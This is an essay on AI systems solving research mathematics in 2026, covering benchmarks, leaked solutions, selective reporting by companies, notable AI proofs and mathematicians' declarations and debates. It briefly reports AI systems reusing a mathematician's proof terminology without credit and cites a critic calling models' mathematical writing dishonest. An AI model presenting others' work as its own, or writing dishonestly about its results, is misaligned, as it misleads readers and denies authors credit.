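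"Leaked" can mean several things, however. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes a spectrum that runs from reproducing a published solution to recombining known techniques in ways that can count as legitimate research. A June problem by Richard Schwartz of Brown University falls in between. He had altered his own theorem about paper Möbius bands so that nobody could simply quote it, and predicted that an AI system would have to find a new proof or understand his and translate it. Three systems translated his proof. Some copied his terminology and even his labels without crediting him for the argument. The organizers said this would count as plagiarism if a human did it. Translating the proof still took mathematical work, but it is poor evidence that the systems had an original idea.

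Questions also lose their value as tests once the answers are public. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that a system called Ansatz passed all ten June problems, one of them with a partial result. But the human solutions had been online for months, and the study relied on an AI model to verify Ansatz's full solutions.

Testing on open problems avoids the most obvious kind of leak, provided the problems really are open. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Kevin Weil, then an OpenAI vice president, claimed in October 2025 that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved Erdős problems. Thomas Bloom, who maintains the website that lists them, replied that GPT-5 had only found solutions already in the literature.

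A company can also choose which results to announce. Tao (2026) writes in *Mathematics in the age of AI* that "successes are announced and failures are not". According to Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, OpenAI posed about 4,000 open problems for its October release and reported results on 372. It claimed full solutions to 63 percent of those, or about 6 percent of the problems posed. Adamczewski and Bloom fixed their list in advance. They gave five models 68 open Erdős problems, with a budget of $300 for each, and GPT-6 Astra scored 3 percent while the others scored nothing. But Epoch AI (2026), which runs the benchmark, counted 17 of the problems solved by late October, including any that people solved without AI.

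Selective reporting is a good reason to distrust claims about how often AI succeeds, but a much weaker reason to doubt that AI can reason at all, because one real success is enough to show that it can. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) makes this argument about the unit distance problem.

Nobody could rule out human help in the first round. OpenAI's models had received "expert feedback" from mathematicians, while Google said its process involved no human intervention. Williams asked Howlett how anyone could judge "how much is human and how much is AI" once people were involved. The organizers ran the systems themselves in the later rounds, which largely answered this objection, and the scores stayed high.

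The objection that the tests are narrow is harder to answer. Abouzaid told Roberts that the team had avoided questions involving pictures, because the models were bad at visual reasoning, and questions that needed long answers. The page limit has since grown from five to twelve, but all three rounds tested only the third of Williams's parts. The later scores are good evidence that AI systems can reason their way to a proof once someone has posed the question, but the tests didn't measure whether the systems can choose the question themselves.

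### Hairer's reply to a student

Roberts opened her First Proof article with an email to Hairer from a high school student who worried that AI would soon make mathematicians useless. If a machine were much better at solving problems, the student asked, "doesn't mathematics lose a part of its magic?" Hairer replied that mathematics was "quite 'safe'". He said that LLMs had become good at solving made-up problems, but that he had not seen a plausible example of one "coming up with a genuinely new idea and/or concept".

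He was describing what he had seen, and in early February his claim was reasonable. Even the idea that impressed Kolda turned out to be in an older paper. The claim is also hard to test because, as Litt told Howlett, "Nothing in math is totally without precedent". A workable standard is whether experts on a problem had missed the idea. By that standard, the claim held for only about three months after Roberts reported it.

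It stopped holding with the unit distance problem, Erdős's question about pairs of points exactly one unit apart. In an ordinary square grid of n points, each interior point has four neighbors at distance 1, which gives about 2n pairs. Shrinking the grid so that a distance of 5 becomes 1 gives more pairs. Because 3² + 4² = 5², each interior point has twelve partners, four along the grid lines and eight at a slant, for a total of about 6n. Choosing a larger distance whose square is a sum of two squares in many ways gives still more, but the gain is slow. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better, meaning that for any fixed ε above 0 the number of pairs stays below n^(1+ε) once n is large enough.

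In May 2026 OpenAI's model found arrangements that exceed this bound. *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the Princeton mathematician Noga Alon calling it a "spectacular solution". Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Johnson that the model was general-purpose, with no special tuning for mathematics, and had worked without human input. Experts had been looking for 80 years, so the construction was new to them, though its ingredients may not have been.

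The Jacobian conjecture concerns maps that move points according to polynomial formulas. One such map sends (x, y) to (x, y + x²), and it is undone by another polynomial map that sends (x, y) to (x, y − x²). A number called the Jacobian determinant measures how much a map stretches or shrinks space near each point. According to the conjecture, if this number is the same everywhere and is not zero, some polynomial map always undoes the original.

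On July 19, Alpöge presented a counterexample in three dimensions that he had found with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Checking it takes two calculations, one to show that the determinant is constant and one to show that the map sends two different points to the same place, so it cannot be undone. The conjecture also fails in every higher dimension, because one can add coordinates that the map leaves unchanged.

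In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), Tao writes that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify and highly unlikely to be found by brute force. If Tao is right, trying an enormous number of possibilities probably does not explain how it was found.

There is less evidence that the models produce new concepts. *What the Machine Invented* (2026) looks for new mathematical tools in 38 groups of results from OpenAI's October release. It identifies some new constructions and methods of proof, along with known theorems applied in new settings and adaptations whose sources needed better credit. The literature searches were incomplete, so experts may still recognize some of the "new" tools from earlier work. Hairer himself told Johnson in June that "everybody's impressed", though he still found the models' writing dishonest.

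### Szegedy's forecast

Szegedy's prediction that a computer system would match or exceed the best human problem-solvers by 2026 now looks about right, though it must have looked rash to many readers in 2023. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), LessWrong forum contributor djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 had been solved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results that included the Riemann hypothesis. That was more than from 1992 to 2025 combined, and the previous record for a single year was four.

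Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of the human results of the past decade. This count does not support some people's suspicion that AI was mainly good at finding counterexamples, which can be easier than proving a general theorem.

Szegedy's forecast did not specify a test, and no controlled contest has compared the strongest systems with the best mathematicians on the same unsolved problems. The systems' results are also still uneven, as their scores on the Erdős problems show. But human mathematicians have never solved that many leading problems in half a year, and it would be unreasonable to judge Szegedy wrong because the systems also fail often.

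### Posing the problems

People posed every problem in djbinder's ranking and every question in First Proof. Williams told Johnson it was a misconception that mathematicians just pull conjectures from a box and try to prove them. She said a geologist could ask for the average color of a rock on Earth, but the question probably wouldn't be interesting. Bubeck likewise said that OpenAI's models "don't have broader agendas".

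No score yet measures whether AI can produce interesting conjectures or useful definitions, and Abouzaid, Williams and their colleagues wrote in June that they had no concrete proposals for an experiment to measure this. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) reports that some mathematicians think AI will never be creative enough to open up new fields. But according to Plus Magazine, Tsimerman ended his Fields Medal lecture in July by suggesting that within a few years AI would be superhuman at mathematics, and that it would propose conjectures and insightful definitions as well as proofs.

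Abouzaid told Roberts that mathematicians tend to judge a solved problem by the questions it leads to, and that an answer can disappoint them if it closes off further questions. A good test of mathematical reasoning would probably have to be slow, because it may take years to see which questions are fruitful.

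## AI as a collaborator and as a threat

If AI systems learn to pose good questions as well as answer them, it is unclear what work mathematicians would have left. People also call AI a threat to mathematics because it might spoil mathematicians' taste, their shared sense of which problems and proofs are worth having. It might supply answers nobody understands, in a field that exists largely for the sake of understanding. And the companies that build it might end up deciding what mathematicians study.

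Each of these could happen without the others. A company could publish every detail of its methods and still put mathematicians out of work. A model too weak to replace anyone could still draw money and students towards the problems it handles well.

### What mathematicians told Roberts in 2023

Roberts's 2023 article, *A.I. Is Coming for Mathematics, Too*, briefly touches on all four worries. Tao talked about breaking a taboo, referring to his colleagues' fears for the beauty of their subject and for themselves. Ellenberg preferred to ask what machines could do for mathematicians. Venkatesh was concerned about understanding. He did not oppose thoughtful use of technology to support it, but he thought mathematicians had to be mindful of how they used the technology.

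Harris worried about control, and told Roberts that research mathematics might have different goals and values from the technology and defense industries. He had pointed out in his newsletter that one speaker at a National Academies workshop on AI and mathematical reasoning came from Booz Allen Hamilton, a contractor for the US military and intelligence agencies.

Williamson opened his talk at the UCLA workshop with a line adapted from George Orwell's 1945 essay on the atomic bomb. He said deep learning was likely to affect everyone profoundly within five years, yet it had caused less discussion than one might expect, though by 2026 it was widely discussed.

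### Two replies to the article

In *Why AI won't replace mathematicians*, Bernoff accused the Times of jumping on the "AI will take our jobs" bandwagon and said Roberts had misunderstood what research mathematicians do. He had studied mathematics at MIT, where one professor would stop in the middle of a proof to draw pictures of the ideas on what he called the "intuition board". Bernoff argued that the real work was intuitive in this way and consisted of defining fruitful concepts, choosing questions and finding new proofs that open up new areas. He doubted that AI would ever do this work at a useful level, so he considered mathematicians' jobs safe.

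The objection applies more to the headline than to the article, in which Venkatesh and others plainly care about more than manipulating symbols. Bernoff's account of research is close to the one Williams gave Roberts in 2026, but it doesn't support his conclusion about jobs. If universities hire people mainly to solve problems, a machine that solves problems endangers those jobs even if it never produces a fruitful idea.

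The computer scientist Lance Fortnow was "not immediately scared" for a different reason. In *Automating Mathematicians* (2023), on the blog Computational Complexity, he noted that the article was mostly about Lean and SAT solvers, and that people used Lean mainly to verify theorems they already knew. He thought Lean might even make life harder for mathematicians if journals began to demand formal proofs. He wanted an AI system that could take a sketch of a proof, fill in the details and write it up, but he didn't expect one soon.

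### Mathematicians who welcome the tools

Fortnow's wish came true about two and a half years later. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) describes how Vakil and two colleagues used systems built on Google's Gemini to study the ways a sphere can sit inside certain abstract spaces. A system first proved a simple case, and its proof revealed a structure that the mathematicians had not noticed. This helped them sketch a much more general argument, and the AI filled in the details at their request. Vakil asked afterwards who the idea was due to.

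Ellenberg and Williamson also got a good answer to Ellenberg's question about what machines can do for mathematicians. In October 2025, they and three colleagues were studying the orderings of a deck of cards. With three cards, the order 213 can be turned into 321 by two swaps that each put a higher card ahead of a lower one, passing through either 231 or 312. These four orders form a square, with a swap along each side. In larger decks, the set of orders between two given ones can be extremely complicated, and the team wanted to maximize one measure of that complexity.

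The team used AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which an LLM writes programs and repeatedly modifies them to find better solutions. Overnight it produced a program of about 50 lines. Ellenberg realized that the program shrank to about five lines if the number of cards was a power of 2, and the team could then work out what it was doing. The orders it found formed enormous hypercubes, the higher-dimensional versions of a square. Nobody had asked AlphaEvolve to look for hypercubes, and Williamson said the structure had been "for 50 years in front of our nose".

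This is close to the use of technology that Venkatesh had said he could accept. AlphaEvolve found the example, but people worked out what it meant, and they understood more by the end.

Ernest Ryu, then at UCLA, worked with ChatGPT to prove that a 1983 method for finding the lowest point of a function always settles down instead of bouncing around the minimum forever. ChatGPT kept producing wrong proofs that contained some correct steps. Ryu picked those out and fed them back, and after about 12 hours of work over three days he had a proof of a simplified version. The full proof took a few more days. He later took leave from UCLA to join OpenAI.

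Tao was enthusiastic too. He told Quanta that mathematicians, who had always studied one problem at a time, would be able to tackle thousands at once and do statistics on the results. Venkatesh still worried that they would lose direct experience of understanding. As of April 2026, Quanta's reporter had not spoken to anyone who thought AI would replace mathematicians.

### The Leiden Declaration

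The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026) grew out of a conference at Leiden University in September 2025. A working group of 16, led by Jim Portegies of Eindhoven University of Technology, drafted it over the following eight months. The group included Harris; Kra, who had chosen AI as the theme of the Seattle meeting; Barany, who had doubted that AlphaGeometry was much of a milestone; and Johannes Schmitt of ETH Zurich, who had told Quanta in April that LLMs had become "good conversation partners".

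The group set out five concerns and a long series of recommendations, of which these are the most closely related:

| Concern | Recommendations |
|---|---|
| Plausible but faulty proofs overwhelm reviewers | Authors disclose their use of AI and take responsibility for every error |
| Models reuse mathematicians' work without credit or consent | Authors look for the original sources, and developers train on papers only with consent |
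| Jobs and grants reward the use of AI for its own sake | Governments pay for public computing, and funders consider the declaration's values |
| Companies announce results in press releases and blog posts | Societies insist on peer review, and governments consult experts |
| Companies' interests determine which questions people study | Universities and governments set up laboratories independent of industry |

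Most of the group's document is about who controls mathematics and who gets credit for it, which makes it closer to Harris's 2023 worry than to anyone else's. The group did not call for a ban on AI or list being outperformed by it among its concerns, but it warned that the changes would often hit students and early-career researchers hardest. The International Mathematical Union endorsed the document, which had 2,616 signatories by June 19. They included Tao and Scholze, according to *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI* (Harris, 2026).

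### What OpenAI did not disclose

Roberts's article of June 2, 2026, *As A.I. Makes Strides in Mathematics, Mathematicians Urge Caution*, is largely a conversation with three of the declaration's authors: Harris, Ursula Martin of Oxford and Rodrigo Ochigame, a historian and anthropologist of computing at Leiden. OpenAI had announced its unit distance proof less than two weeks earlier. Tsimerman had said he would accept the work for any journal "without hesitation". Martin called what the companies were doing "absolutely extraordinary" but objected to how they presented it. She said that OpenAI had put a great deal of resources into Erdős's problems and "got lucky with this one", and that nobody outside the company heard about the failures.

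Ochigame complained that OpenAI had released a flashy video but had disclosed nothing about its methods, the prompts people had written, the training data or the computing power the model had used. The missing details do not cast doubt on the proof, which OpenAI published and outside experts vouched for. But without them, outsiders cannot tell how much computing power a success takes or how much the prompts contributed. They had to trust Bubeck's statement that the model had worked without human input.

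Google DeepMind was secretive, as OpenAI was. Portegies told Scientific American, for *Mathematicians sign declaration to rein in AI use*, that the company took more than a year to publish AlphaProof's methods in a peer-reviewed journal. Harris described mathematics to Roberts as a gift economy, in which people share their results and expect credit rather than payment. Companies benefit by training models on the published work, which Ochigame said they did in the hope of improving the models' reasoning in general. According to the declaration, mathematics suits this purpose because automatic proof checking gives developers an effectively unlimited supply of training feedback.

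### "An outdated profession"

Roberts asked the three whether people might see the declaration as a futile effort, with mathematicians "circling the wagons in order to save an outdated profession". Ochigame answered that no technology would make mathematics obsolete, because its most precious aspects, such as the collective quest to understand intricate ideas, "cannot ever be automated". Ochigame worried that a handful of corporations would impose "an impoverished view of mathematics" so forcefully that they destroyed the institutions mathematics depends on, and saw nothing futile in resisting that. Harris reprinted the question and Ochigame's reply in *"there's this like massive exogenous force" haunting mathematics*, a post in his newsletter, Silicon Reckoner.

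This is a good answer about mathematics but only a partial one about the profession, because people can go on caring about mathematics after universities stop paying them to do it. Ochigame implicitly concedes this by expressing fear for the institutions.

Harris thought the reply should have settled the matter, and he was annoyed that journalists kept writing about fear. *Science* had called the declaration a "public cry for help". Harris said that outrage, disgust or indignation would describe it more fairly. He also said that the group had been discussing the release date for more than a month, so the declaration was not a response to OpenAI's proof. He is convincing about the timing but less so about the mood, since the document has a section headed "Potential threats" and Ochigame told Roberts outright what there was to worry about.

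### Critics of the declaration

Christoph Sorger, secretary general of the International Mathematical Union, did not expect every colleague to agree with every sentence of the Leiden Declaration, Gizmodo reported. The mathematician David Bachman agreed with much of it. In a piece also titled *The Leiden Declaration*, he praised the passages on attribution but argued that the recommendations did more to preserve the culture of mathematics than its values.

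Citation was one of his examples. Mathematicians cite the results they use directly, but not the older results on which those depend. As AI-generated proofs build on one another, human work will move further down the chain, even if every model cites its sources perfectly. Bachman thought faster progress might simply require accepting this. He also objected that the group had listed harmful uses of AI, such as warfare and surveillance, without mentioning any wider benefits.

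His best objection concerned proofs that no human can read. He imagined that the shortest proof of the Riemann hypothesis might be 10 billion lines long, and asked whether mathematicians should reject such a proof even if a computer had verified it. The declaration suggests that societies might require human descriptions of the central arguments in AI-generated work, but it does not cover cases where nobody can supply one. Five months later, the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis made the question a practical one.

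### Tao from July to September

The June article seems to be Roberts's latest on AI and mathematics, so her interviews record the argument as it stood before the Jacobian counterexample and the much larger results that followed. Tao's position changed a good deal in those months.

In July, Terence Tao spoke at the International Congress of Mathematicians in Philadelphia. Simons Foundation's *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math* (2026) describes how he divided problem solving into stages. Someone has to produce and verify a proof, and AI was already fairly good at both. Then people have to explain the proof well enough for others to follow, the community has to find it worth using, and eventually it may reach a textbook. Engineers and physicists learn mathematics from textbooks, so a proof that gets stuck at the second stage is of little use to them. Tao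 said that AI also owes much of its success to centuries of textbooks. He still expected mathematicians to decide where to use it, saying, "We set the rules on what's acceptable or not".

On September 8, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. Three days later, Tao and 24 other Fields medalists issued a declaration, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), which Tao published on his blog. They argued that solving a famous problem used to be a sure sign of new ideas, which other mathematicians would then spend years simplifying and teaching. AI companies were using the same problems as benchmarks, and the medalists wrote that the resulting "mass production" of true-or-false answers could destroy fertile ground for new ideas. Their concern involves taste as well as understanding, because a problem's value had always depended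 on what people learned from working on it.

Hairer also signed, seven months after telling a student that mathematics was "quite 'safe'". *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion* (Howlett, 2026) reports that Tao, who had appeared in a promotional video for OpenAI a few months before, now called it "that infamous advertisement".

The declaration had more than 7,000 signatures within a week, but Timothy Gowers, another Fields medalist, published a post explaining why he had not signed. Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind wrote in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) that the medalists' objections "will not age well". He argued that what counts as understanding had changed before, and that no individual can fully absorb the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof runs to thousands of pages. He suggested that interpreting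 an AI system's output might take a community of mathematicians.

Nguyen is right that mathematicians have long accepted proofs too big for one person. But they produced one such proof over decades, while hundreds of OpenAI papers arrived in October. Cohn (2026), in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, gives another reason not to settle for answers: people who lack crucial understanding cannot work out what to ask next.

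The October release also tested Tao's remark about setting the rules. In September, a new Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (2026) had started work at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. According to the Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on OpenAI’s October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026), the group first advised leading AI companies not to test advanced mathematical problems on internal models, and OpenAI ignored this advice while claiming the group's support. Mathematicians had no means of enforcing the advice, and the Leiden group had already acknowledged in June that they had no formal role in companies' decisions.

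### Tsimerman, Goldberg and the next generation

Tsimerman is comfortable treating mathematics as problem solving, because that is what he loves about it. "When you're zoomed in, you just want to win," he says in Quanta Magazine's *Sometimes Being First Means Seeing the End Before Anyone Else* (2026). In July he expected AI to be better than mathematicians at doing mathematics within two years. He had stopped taking graduate students because he feared preparing them for a career that might not exist. The assurance that understanding will always matter is little comfort to someone like him, and he said that many people who enjoy mathematics mainly for the problems might not want to continue.

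He has moved his research towards AI safety, where he thinks mathematicians could study how groups of AI agents behave and prove that the agents will not act in unintended ways. Others share his concern about the wider risks. Ben Green announced in *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk* (2026) that 42 mathematicians in the society had written to its president about AI's possible danger to humanity. Green argued that mathematicians could see how fast AI was developing without relying on what the companies said. Tao supported the letter.

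Some people still thought the alarm was premature. Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics* (August 2026) called AI models "nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians". It included Claude's attempt at the Riemann hypothesis among recent results that showed the models' abilities and limits. Claude and Alpöge had the proof by November.

Leslie Ann Goldberg, a computer scientist at Oxford, writes in *Mathematics and AI* (2026) that she too doubted AI could solve major problems until she saw it for herself at the end of July. By late September, she says, a single prompt could settle some research problems, including a few she had tried and failed to solve. The prompt only had to name the problem, suggest some earlier work to build on, tell the model not to give up, and ask for a Lean proof and a finished paper. Goldberg calls AI's power in mathematics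 "undeniable" and the result an "existential crisis", the biggest since the end of Hilbert's program, the 1920s attempt to prove that mathematics was free of contradictions.

Goldberg thinks it has become very difficult, and probably impossible, to find suitable problems for doctoral students. She blames this partly on AI, since a new model may soon do in minutes what takes a student four years, and partly on the practice of judging young mathematicians by the open problems they solve. Established professors can carry on as before. She expects AI to dominate problem solving for about 20 years, after which mathematics will need people with deep new ideas, and there will be none if the young have left.

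Her argument depends on AI never producing such ideas, which she believes but Tsimerman does not. If he is right, training more mathematicians will not keep them ahead of AI. It could still preserve human understanding, which Goldberg considers the purpose of mathematics.

They disagree less about the present. Tsimerman doesn't know what to do with a graduate student who has little interest in AI, and Goldberg can't find a problem for that student to work on. She mostly agrees with Tao that mathematicians should give less weight to solving open problems and more to human understanding. Although Bachman criticized the Leiden Declaration, he also wanted universities to adopt new standards for tenure and new ways to recognize human contributions.
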